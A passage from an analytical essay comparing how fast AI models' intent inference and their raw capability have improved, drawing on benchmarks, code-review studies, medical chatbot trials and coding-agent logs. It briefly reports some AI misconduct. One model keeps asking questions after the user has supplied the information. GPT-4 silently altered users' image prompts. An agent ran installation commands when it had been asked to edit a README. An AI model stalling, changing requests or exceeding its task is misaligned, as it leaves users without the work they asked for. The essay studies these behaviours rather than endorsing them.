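| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 68.0% | 77.4% | 68.6% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same average score, but Qwen tends to answer, while Claude tends to keep asking questions even after the user has supplied the missing information. A single clarification score would hide this difference, and Claude would score much higher than Qwen on a benchmark with more users who make vague requests.

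Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, were not reliably better at deciding whether to ask. OpenAI's o3 did worse than GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3. R1 did beat V3 on the opening request, where the right choice is to ask, by 84.6% to 64.7%, but o3 still trailed GPT-4.1 there. Larger models did seem to do better. The average rose from 57.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 74.7% for the 72-billion-parameter version, and from 71.2% for the smaller Llama 3.1 to 77.1% for the larger. So the decision to ask isn't independent of capability either, at least among models from 2025 and earlier.

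If the independent component were entirely a matter of habit, scores on an interpretation test where models can't ask questions should track capability closely. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) is close to such a test. Models infer people's interests from logs of what they watched, liked and skipped, and must cite enough evidence for each interest. The rank correlation between the models' scores and a public rating of how well they follow instructions was 0.55 across all eight models, but −0.1 among the six with the highest ratings.

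Six models are too few to support a conclusion. Leaving out one of them, a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, changes the correlation from −0.1 to about 0.36. A rating for following instructions is also a narrow measure of capability. And the models mostly failed by citing too little evidence for an interest, which is partly a failure of execution rather than interpretation. Whether interpretation alone correlates with capability is still an open question.

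Abilities tend to build up over successive models, but habits can change suddenly. A developer can change how readily a model asks questions from one release to the next, and a sentence in the instructions can change it immediately, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tests by Pu and colleagues. A forecaster who fits a smooth trend to elicitation scores should therefore allow for sudden jumps in either direction.

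## Which has improved faster across model generations

To compare the two rates of improvement, researchers have to give several generations of models the same tasks twice, once with the aim fully stated and once with it unclear. Both scores need room to rise or fall. If a model already completes 98% of the tasks when the aim is stated, its capability score can hardly rise, and changes in the gap between the scores will mostly reflect changes in the other score. A score near zero is also a problem, because something other than intent inference, such as a limit on the number of steps, may be holding it down.

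Few published series come close to this. Most studies of the intent gap tested models in a single round, and leaderboards that track models over time usually report only one of the two scores.

### When the user's aim changes

The best available comparison comes from *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), which turns tasks from four benchmarks into conversations. Each conversation has an invented history that leads up to the aim of the original problem, so the benchmark's own answer key can grade the result. The user's aim can develop in three ways. Someone looking for a restaurant in New York might reveal that they are vegan, change New York to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking a table. In the main test, each kind of change happens twice, so the user makes six changes over seven turns.

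By the last turn, the user has said everything the model needs. The test therefore measures interpretation (combining scattered statements and discarding outdated ones) rather than elicitation (getting missing information from the user). For the same reason, the drop in score isn't quite an intent gap.

The table shows the percentage scores of three successive GPT models on the test. The last column gives the gain in log-odds from GPT 5.1 to GPT 5.5.

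| Task (number of problems) | Fully stated: GPT 5.1, 5.2, 5.5 | Changing aim: GPT 5.1, 5.2, 5.5 | Log-odds gain: stated, changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (100) | 72, 77, 80 | 66, 61, 71 | 0.44, 0.23 |
| Search (100) | 49, 53, 65 | 34, 50, 57 | 0.66, 0.95 |
| Arithmetic (200) | 98, 99, 99 | 82, 83, 80.5 | 0.70, −0.10 |
| Software (50) | 72, 80, 86 | 0, 62, 80 | 0.87, undefined |

Capability improved faster on database queries, by 8 points compared with 5. On search, the harder condition gained more, 23 points compared with 16. The order is the same in log-odds in both cases, so it doesn't depend on the choice of scale here.

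Starting from GPT 5.2 instead of GPT 5.1 reverses both results. From GPT 5.2 to GPT 5.5, database query scores rose 3 points when the task was fully stated and 10 when the aim changed, while search scores rose 12 and 7. The samples are too small to show which pair of results is right. From GPT 5.1 to GPT 5.5, the gap between the fully stated and changing-aim scores changed by 3 points for database queries and −7 for search. If the four scores behind each comparison were independent, the standard errors would be about 9 and 10 points. The models all answered the same problems, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller, but not small enough to tell which pair is right.

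Scores on the fully stated arithmetic problems are at their ceiling, and the 0.70 gain in log-odds comes from two more correct answers out of 200. The score on the problems that aren't fully stated is more informative because it could have risen by 18 points and didn't. This is some evidence that this kind of interpretation didn't improve over the three models.

GPT 5.1's zero on software comes from the test's limit of 100 tool calls per turn. The model spent nearly all of them reading the code and ran out before finishing, as did Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, which also scored zero. A forecaster should drop that figure and start from GPT 5.2 instead. From there, the score rose by 18 points on tasks where the user's aim changes and by 6 on fully stated tasks. In simpler software conversations where the user only revealed details, GPT 5.1 scored 50% and GPT 5.5 scored 80%, again a larger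 gain than on the fully stated tasks. But with 50 problems, the differences between these gains are also within about one or two standard errors of zero.

When the user only revealed details over three turns, which is the case most like an ordinary vague request, GPT 5.1 scored 45% and GPT 5.5 scored 46%. On fully stated searches, GPT 5.5 was 16 points better. Oddly, GPT 5.5 scored higher, at 57%, in longer conversations that also included revisions and switches, possibly because the models could run up to 50 searches per turn and so had more chances to find the answer.

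Tack and colleagues also tested two versions of Kimi, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. From K2.5 to K2.6, search scores rose from 44% to 55% when the task was fully stated and from 30% to 52% when the aim changed, which agrees with the GPT result for search. On database queries, the two scores rose by 3 and 2 points, respectively. The two versions' software scores aren't comparable because K2.6 had twice the tool budget.

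### How much of the loss is about intent

A model may score lower in a long conversation because it loses track of the user's aim or because it is bad at long conversations in general. Tack and colleagues tested GPT 5.1 on arithmetic and found that changes of aim lowered its score, while extra length did not. It scored 87% in four-turn conversations with three changes of aim, and 87.5% when they added three turns that only repeated earlier ones. When the three added turns changed the aim again instead, it scored 82%.

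They also asked GPT 5.1, after each turn, what the user currently wanted. Another model judged its answers correct 98% of the time with two reveals and 96% with two revisions, but only 82% with two switches of task. Models seem to add and correct details well, but have more trouble working out which details still apply after the user switches tasks.

Even a model that knows the user's aim may fail to act on it. GPT 5.5 scored 65% on database queries when the user switched tasks twice, compared with 80% on the stated versions. When the simulator restated the user's full current aim at every turn, it scored 75%. The remaining 5-point gap can't come from failing to infer the aim, since the model had just been told it. The old requests still in the conversation presumably distracted it. Five points on 100 problems could be chance, but GPT 5.5 scored below 80% with the aim restated in every kind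 of conversation tested.

A rise in the changing-aim score across generations could mean that models infer the aim better, or that they ignore distractions better, which counts as capability. Tack and colleagues ran the restatement control on only one model, so their results don't show which of the two improved between GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5. Repeating the control on each generation would take little effort and make the series much more useful.

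### Reasoning and model size

New model generations usually differ from old ones in several ways at once, so comparisons that change one thing at a time help show which changes matter.

More reasoning before each reply made little difference. When reasoning was switched on, GPT 5.1's changing-aim score fell from 83% to 82% on arithmetic and rose from 64% to 66% on database queries, while its fully stated scores moved by a point or less. This fits the uneven results for reasoning models on deciding when to ask for clarification, but a test of one model on two kinds of problem is weak evidence.

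Size seems to matter more, at least among small models. The three sizes of GPT 5.4 did about equally well on fully stated arithmetic problems. When the aim changed, the full model and mini stayed close together, but nano, the smallest, dropped much further.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, found that model size had a much larger effect on a related skill. They gave models familiar tasks with unusual instructions, such as to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. Then they measured how often each model gave the usual answer anyway, counting only problems it had solved under normal instructions. They tested five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, which share a design and training recipe.

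On three multiple-choice tests, the smallest model ignored the unusual instruction 71% to 96% of the time, and the largest ignored it 0.5% to 4% of the time. The sentiment task is the best comparison of the rates of improvement. On one set of social-media comments, ordinary accuracy rose only from 88% to 90% with model size, while the share of unusual instructions ignored fell from 96% to 3%, so nearly all the benefit of a bigger model was in doing what the user asked.

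There were exceptions. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the largest model ignored the instruction to double the answer in 18% of cases, compared with 5% for the next largest. The medium-sized models were also very sensitive to wording. The model with 9 billion parameters failed on financial news 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three phrasings of the same instruction.

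But these instructions stated exactly what the user wanted, so failing to follow them counts as a failure of capability under the definitions used so far. The study is relevant because a small model's habit of doing the usual thing would also get in the way when the unusual aim is only implied. It doesn't show that bigger models are better at recognising such an aim.

Making models larger may do less to improve their ability to ask for help. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes ProactiveBench, which tested 22 image-reading models on problems they couldn't solve without the user's help. For example, a model asked to name an object hidden behind blocks should ask the user to uncover it. A version of InternVL3 with 1 billion parameters scored 27.1%, while the version with 8 billion scored 12.7%. An older LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters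 scored 24.8%, while a newer one with 72 billion scored 13%.

The smaller models' higher scores don't show that asking gets worse with size, because they don't reflect better judgement. When the researchers replaced the sensible suggestions with absurd ones, such as rewinding the video when the task was to interpret a sketch, models that had looked proactive chose the absurd ones just as readily. Some small models were just more willing to pick any option that wasn't an answer. The result is evidence that size alone didn't teach these models when to ask, though many of them are well behind the current frontier.

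### A fast rise on a test of asking

The largest improvement in any of these series is on HiL-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks with blockers that an agent can clear only by asking. In May 2026, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best agents scored around 30% when they had to ask and 80% to 90% with full information. By early December, the leading score when agents had to ask was close to 80%, a gain of about 50 points. Full-information scores could have risen by at most 20 points.

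The leaderboard maintained by Trinh and colleagues shows how large the new models' intent gaps could be at most, even without their full-information scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% when it has to ask and averaged about 80% with full information in the original tests, a gap of about 42 points. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3% when it has to ask, so its gap can't exceed 23 points even if it completes every fully stated task. If Opus 4.6's full-information score still holds on the current version of the test, the gap between these two scores narrowed by at least 19 points from the best model of early 2026 to the best of late 2026. The gap must have narrowed by some amount unless Opus 4.6's full-information score is now below 61%.

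The answer is less certain in log-odds. Going from 38.3% to 77.3% is a gain of 1.70, and for capability to have gained as much, Fable 5.2 would need a full-information score of about 96%, which is high but possible. The raw gain also exaggerates how much the skill of asking improved, because an attempt succeeds only if the agent clears every blocker, and a model passes if any of three attempts succeeds. Suppose each task has four blockers, and the agent clears each one independently and makes no other mistakes. A pass rate of 38.3% over three attempts then means about a 15% chance of success in each attempt, which requires clearing 62% of blockers (0.62⁴ ≈ 0.15). A pass rate of 77.3% means about a 39% chance in each attempt, or clearing 79% of blockers. Going from 62% to 79% is a gain of only about 0.8 in log-odds, which capability would match with a full-information score of about 90%.

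The GPT models on the same leaderboard seem to have improved even faster, from 4.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 9.7% for GPT-5.4 to 39.7% for GPT-5.5 and 65.3% for GPT-6 Astra. But these scores may not all be comparable. The first two are almost the same as in Trinh and colleagues' paper, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 score about 15 points higher on the leaderboard than in the paper. If the test changed and only some of the older models were rerun on the new version, part of the jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 comes from that change.

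Scores also didn't rise steadily. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, below Opus 4.7's 41.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, below GPT-5.5. Each score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so both dips could be noise. A straight line through any three of these models' scores could still have given a very misleading forecast for the fourth.

It is also unclear how far the improvement extends beyond HiL-Bench, since two-thirds of its tasks are public and developers can train on similar ones. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested four frontier models on 43 planning problems, such as scheduling drivers, in which an operator knew facts missing from both the request and the records. The models' first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of cases, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts from the start.

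Zhou also included facts that sounded relevant but didn't affect the best plan. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better than indiscriminate ones. This was a single round of tests in November 2026, so it can't show a trend. But the result makes it harder to believe that the rise on HiL-Bench reflects an equally large improvement in asking questions in general.

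### What maintainers would accept

The evidence people cite most readily for a widening gap concerns code. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a study in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified and decided whether they would merge each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

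For the main analysis, maintainers saw only patches that had passed the automated tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI. METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted, and they would have merged only 68% of those. METR treated 68% as the highest rate anyone could expect, so a model whose patches they would have merged 34% of the time received an adjusted score of 50%.

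On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7, which is solid evidence that their levels differ. Even after the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests wouldn't have been merged.

The evidence on speed is much weaker. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5, so a difference of zero is within the usual 95% range. Other ways of cutting the data give quite different answers:

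| Comparison | How much more slowly acceptance rose, points a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, without the adjustment | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Leading models only (without GPT-5) | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

Acceptance rose faster than the automated score among the scikit-learn maintainers, the largest group in the study (two of the four maintainers). METR's standard errors also omit the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points. METR calls the difference in trend only suggestive.

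Even the 9.6 points don't necessarily mean that maintainers' standards are getting harder for models to meet. To be merged, a patch has to pass the tests and then be accepted by a maintainer. If maintainers accept a fixed share of the patches that pass, say half, every 10-point rise in the pass rate adds only 5 points to the merge rate, so the merge rate rises more slowly even though maintainers are no harder to satisfy. In METR's sample, the pass rate rose from about 32% for the oldest model to 66% for the newest. With a constant share accepted, the merge rate would have risen roughly 12 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, slightly more than METR found. The data are therefore consistent with maintainers accepting a steady share of the patches that pass the tests.

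Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same numbers, that models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. It left out one model at a time and predicted its merge rate from the others. A flat line had a smaller average squared error (0.0100) than a rising one (0.0129) or a single step up in late 2024 (0.0117). The conclusion is far too strong, because with five noisy points a flat line will often predict best even when there is a real but modest rise, since it has fewer parameters to estimate. METR's breakdown also shows improvement that the merge rate misses. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. The essay does make a fair point about how little the merge data reveal about the trend.

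Acceptance is only a partial proxy for intent inference, because maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches mix intent inference with execution. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, which is usually poor execution. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Following a convention that the task didn't mention does require inference, and a good contributor would pick it up from the surrounding code. But verbose code may just be bad code. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models, and it is hard to say whether it misjudged what maintainers wanted or wrote clumsily.

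A test could separate failures of capability from failures of intent inference by writing out each project's conventions in the request and counting how many rejections disappear. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, which would make them failures of intent inference, but it didn't test this. Unlike most human contributors, the agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a review.

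### Health questions and personal preferences

Health advice also lets us compare intent inference across model generations, because a good answer often depends on something the patient hasn't mentioned. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared 3,500 responses from successive models and other physicians. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for needed context less often than either the older models or the other physicians. Over two months, the share of health responses that OpenAI's automated monitors flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71%.

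Both abilities therefore seem to have improved, but these results can't show which improved faster. The physicians judged a selected set of conversations, while the monitors covered live traffic, and flagged facts aren't directly comparable to missing questions. OpenAI was also assessing its own product. A proper comparison would require the same physicians to score each model's accuracy and context-seeking on the same conversations.

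Tests of personal preferences would suit this purpose well. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. For 1,000 of these, the conversation history can either state the preference plainly or hint at it over several sessions, and the final question is the same. The difference between the two scores comes close to measuring interpretation alone. Scores fell as the preferences became less explicit, but the study tested seven models in a single round.

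Anyone who extends the test to later models should avoid the multiple-choice version, because Guo and colleagues suspect that models could often find the right option by noticing that it looked different from the other three. Scores were closer to chance when a model had to judge one option at a time.

### The series side by side

"Intent" here stands for whichever score depends on intent inference, even where it also depends on execution.

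| Series | Models compared | Which gained more | Strength as evidence on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries with a changing aim | GPT 5.1 to 5.5 | Capability, but intent if the series starts at GPT 5.2 | Very weak: 100 problems |
| Search with a changing aim | GPT 5.1 to 5.5; Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 | Intent, but capability if the GPT series starts at 5.2 | Weak: 100 problems, and no gain when users only revealed details |
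| Arithmetic with a changing aim | GPT 5.1 to 5.5 | Neither clearly | Weak: capability is at its ceiling, though intent had room to improve and didn't |
| Software with a changing aim | GPT 5.2 to 5.5 | Intent | Weak: 50 problems, and tool limits affect the scores |
| HiL-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2 | Intent in points; unclear in log-odds | Moderate for asking on this test, weak for asking in general |
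| Maintainers' decisions on patches | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5 | Capability | Weak: sensitive to the choice of models and projects, and only partly about intent |
| Health questions | GPT-5.5 Instant and older models | Unknown; both improved | Very weak: the two measures aren't comparable |
| Unusual instructions | Qwen3.5, 0.8 to 27 billion parameters | Following the instruction | Strong for size within one family, but the instructions were explicit |
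| ProactiveBench | 22 models that read images | No gain in asking from size | Weak: models differ in much besides size, and many are old |

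## What studies with human participants show

In most of the tests described so far, a language model simulates the user, and the simulated user's goals change only if a script specifies it. Real people may not know what they want until they see some options. They also change their minds, get distracted and keep some things to themselves, all of which makes an assistant's job harder. But people also adapt to their tools. After a poor result, they may write a better request next time, which makes the job easier.

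### People in the assistant's place

Dai and colleagues repeated their shopping test with people as the assistant. Fifty people hired online each questioned a simulated customer for up to 15 turns and then ranked 15 similar products. They put the right product first 48.0% of the time. On the same products, the best of the 14 models, GLM-5.1, did so 36.9% of the time, and the median model about 25%. The customers in this test opened with fairly concrete requests, so the 48% isn't comparable to the 22% that models averaged with the vaguest customers.

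The people may have done better than the models because they asked better questions or because they drew better conclusions from the answers. To find out which, Dai and colleagues had the models guess the product from the people's conversations.

| Who questioned the customer | Who guessed the product | Right first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The same models | about 25% (median) |
| People | Models | 49.5% (median) |
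| People | The same people | 48.0% |

Eight of the 14 models guessed better from these conversations than the people who had conducted them. In this test, the models fell short in eliciting information, not in interpreting it, as their training on text would suggest. This may not hold for every kind of evidence. When Shin and colleagues used recordings of someone's browsing instead of a conversation, people seemed to interpret them better than a model did.

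The models still guessed wrong half the time, even with the better conversations. Some of those conversations probably didn't contain enough information to guess correctly, since the people who held them did no better. It would also help to have people guess from the models' conversations. If they did well, the models' questions would look better than they do now.

The study is small. People beat GLM-5.1 by 11 points, with a standard error of about 9, so chance could easily explain the gap. Their lead over the median model is firmer, at roughly two and a half standard errors. But the study used only five products, and results varied so much between them that five others might have given a different overall result. People found the right antacid 67% of the time, while no model exceeded 39%. For dog treats, seven of the models were right every time, and people were right only two-thirds of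 the time.

The claim that people beat the models depends on first choices alone. On Dai and colleagues' reward measure, the people scored below every model. The reward is 1.5 times the rank score, which runs from 0 to 1, minus 0.02 per turn, and the people's average reward was 0.642. Even if every conversation had lasted all 15 turns, their average rank score would have been at most 0.63. Since 48% of them scored a perfect 1, the others averaged at most 0.28, which means ranking the right product about 11th out of 15. A random order would have scored better on average. People may have taken little care in ranking products below first place, or they may have been scored differently.

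Dai and colleagues also compared their simulated customer with real people. They asked people to pick something they had bought on Amazon and play the customer for one of three models. The models found the right product for 40.9% of the real customers and 42.0% of the simulated ones, in conversations of similar length. This is reassuring, but with about 25 people per model, a difference of ten points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The real customers also knew exactly what they had bought, so the comparison is little evidence about people who are still making up their minds, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

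Doctors seem to have a similar advantage over models when they question patients. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and models interviewed the same simulated patient in 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 48% of cases correctly, taking about 7 turns on average, while the models diagnosed 27% correctly and took about 12. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviews, medical trainees scored 27 points higher than the strongest specialised medical model on objective measures, and experts scored 37 points higher. Experts also got the highest ratings for interviewing, although the best models got higher ratings than experts for diagnostic rigour. Without a replay like the one in the shopping study, it is hard to say how much of these gaps comes from better questions rather than better medical judgement.

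### Medical advice from a chatbot

The best-known evidence that models do worse with people than alone is a randomised trial led by researchers at Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a severe headache caused by bleeding on the brain. Participants had to choose the right level of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions that led them to that choice. Some could consult one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

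| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while chatting with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing the level of care and better at naming conditions.

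On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in their chats with participants, a loss of 26 points. At least another 34 points were lost between the chat and the participant's answer. So somewhat more than half of the total loss occurred because participants left out a relevant condition that the model had named, and the rest because the model never named one.

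Missing information probably explains much of the 26 points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the information needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. In the other nine, the model apparently never got the rest, although participants had the whole scenario in front of them. Nine of 30 is 30%, which is close to the 26 points, but 30 conversations are too few for a precise estimate.

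It would be unfair to blame the participants for this, because patients can't be expected to know which symptoms matter. Doctors ask questions for that reason, and a model that relies on the patient to volunteer the right detail has failed at elicitation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

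The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding on the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), the first had written "worst headache ever" and the second only "terrible". Doctors may well treat the stronger phrase as a warning sign, but a careful assistant would have asked the second person how bad the headache was and how suddenly it had started.

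Users misreading good answers explains only part of the other 34 points. The models also gave people a mixture of right and wrong answers without making clear which to believe. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. Participants then listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were right, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Bean and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so participants would have done far better, scoring about 69%, if they had listed every condition the model suggested.

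At most 26 of the 60 points therefore count as an intent gap, because the rest were lost after the model had named a relevant condition. A clearer explanation would have helped people who got the right answer and didn't use it, but a fuller description of their symptoms would not. Explaining an answer clearly is a separate skill from working out what someone needs.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. The scenarios that were easy for the simulated patients were not the ones that were easy for people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship between the two. This result raises more concern about simulators than the shopping study's does. A possible reason is that a language model can describe a travel mug as well as a shopper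 who remembers buying one, but when it plays a patient, it may describe the case more tidily than most people would. It is probably also quicker to recognise a good answer.

These results come from old models, since the trial ran from August to October 2024. OpenAI told CNA that it had retired the version in the trial and that newer ones make far fewer mistakes (*Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*). Even if that is true, GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when it had all the facts, so better medical knowledge could add little on that measure. The improvement would have to come from better questions and clearer answers. OpenAI's own physician reviews suggest that GPT-5.5 Instant asks for missing context more reliably, but they don't show what patients do with its replies. Newsmax reports that the Oxford team plans to repeat the study over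 time and in other countries, which would be more useful for this forecast than another benchmark.

Results can also be much better when the user knows the subject. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 34 students with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. Medical students know which findings to mention and can judge the model's answers. The same model could therefore appear to succeed or fail depending on who uses it.

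### How people adapt to a better model

People can close part of the intent gap by learning to write better requests. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment that measured this with image generators that are now long out of date. The researchers showed each of 1,893 people a picture and gave them at least ten attempts to reproduce it by describing it to a model. Participants used either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which. Software then scored how closely each result resembled the target.

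People with DALL-E 3 got closer. They also wrote descriptions that were 24% longer, and they were more likely to refine an earlier attempt than to start afresh. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the writing, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's descriptions through DALL-E 3:

1. The old descriptions on the old model gave the baseline.
2. The same descriptions on the new model improved similarity by 0.0084. This is the gain from the model alone.
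3. Descriptions written for the new model improved it by another 0.0079. This is the gain from people adapting.

So about half of the total gain came from the users, though that estimate is rough. Judging by the reported significance level, a 95% interval for the users' share would run from about 6% to 90%. The total gain was also modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The better descriptions made no clear difference on DALL-E 2, presumably because it couldn't use the extra detail.

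A third group used DALL-E 3, but GPT-4 rewrote their descriptions without their knowledge before passing them to the image model. This reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%. GPT-4 often added details that participants hadn't asked for or slightly changed the meaning. It had no access to the target picture and no way to get more information about it, so it filled the gaps with details that generally make a good image, which might have pleased a user who only wanted something attractive.

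GPT-4 guessed when it should have left the request unchanged, and a current model might avoid this mistake. The finding that people adapt their requests to the model is more likely to last. If they adapt to each new model, success in everyday use can rise even when the model is no better at inferring intent. A benchmark that gives every model the same requests will miss that part of the improvement. But these participants could see the target throughout. People who aren't sure what they want have nothing to compare the result with, so they would probably adapt more slowly.

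### Records of real work

Logs of people using coding agents avoid the artificiality of these experiments, but it is much harder to tell from them why someone intervened. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also about twice as likely to let the agent work without approving each action, so they had more reason to step in partway through. Their higher interruption rate therefore doesn't mean that the agent understood them less well.

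On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, though. Its most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. People's reasons for interrupting were just as mixed:

| Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions | Does it suggest a misread request? |
|---|---|---|
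| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Sometimes |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Occasionally |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | No |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | No |
| They had changed the requirements | 5% | No |

Even if misread requests caused every interruption in the top row, that would be only two or three turns in a hundred. Claude itself sorted these reasons into categories, and Anthropic's privacy rules kept its researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

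Users correct agents far more often after the agent has finished than while it is working. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, but they pushed back on its work after about 46% of prompts. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

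That 3% is much lower than we would expect from Anthropic's figures. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of Claude Code's built-in question tool, which would miss questions the agent writes at the end of a reply. Their users also differ from Anthropic's. They were early adopters working in public, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

The 46% covers several kinds of pushback, not only cases where Claude Code misunderstood the user. Some users report that the code doesn't work, which usually points to poor execution. Baumann and colleagues also count a user supplying missing information as a correction. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which uses recorded sessions to simulate users of coding agents, excludes information that the agent could not have had, as well as cases where the user simply moves on to the next step. Under those rules the 46% would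 presumably be lower, though the agent might still have done well to ask for the missing information.

Even an obvious misunderstanding can be hard to classify. In one session, a user asked an agent to update a README file, a software project's introductory page, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The request had been clear from the start, so a fuller one would not obviously have prevented the mistake. If that is the test, the mistake was a failure of capability, even though it looks like a clear case of misread intent.

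The broadest figure is from Google DeepMind, which reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. That could include correcting a misunderstanding, but also fixing a bug, choosing between two sound designs, or writing a few lines because that was quicker than explaining them. An engineer may also steer because the decision is theirs to make. Even an agent with perfect intent inference would leave some of that work to people, especially where they hadn't yet decided what they wanted. Like the maintainers' rejections in METR's study, the 88% combines problems of intent and execution, and it may also include steps people took because they had the authority to decide or found it convenient.

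A lack of steering doesn't prove that the agent understood the user either. When agents wrote virtually all the code in a session, users kept 65% of the lines the agent had produced, compared with 56% when users and agents both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean the agents' work was closer to what users wanted or that users checked it less carefully. Their records also leave out sessions where the user gave up and saved nothing, which may include some of the worst misunderstandings.

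Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That could reflect better inference, better execution, or staff who had learned to write better requests. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the interruption rate stayed roughly level over eight months in 2026, while the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%. If people were handing over larger and vaguer jobs, a steady interruption rate would be a sign of progress, but the logs don't record how much users left unstated in each request.

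## How far training can improve intent inference

A trend in intent inference depends partly on what developers trained their models to do. If models ask poor questions because nobody has trained them to ask good ones, a developer who starts doing so could break the trend within a single release. The past trend is a better guide to future models if current ones ask poor questions despite a serious effort to train them. The published training experiments use models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and in most of them a small amount of training helped noticeably.

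### Why ordinary training favours guessing

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grade scores each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. Suppose a request for the "top customers" could mean the largest by revenue or by number of orders, and a model attempts it eight times. Three attempts rank by revenue and pass. Training then makes ranking by revenue more likely, even if the model had no reason to choose it. Trinh and colleagues point out that a lucky guess earns the same score as an answer from an agent that asked first.

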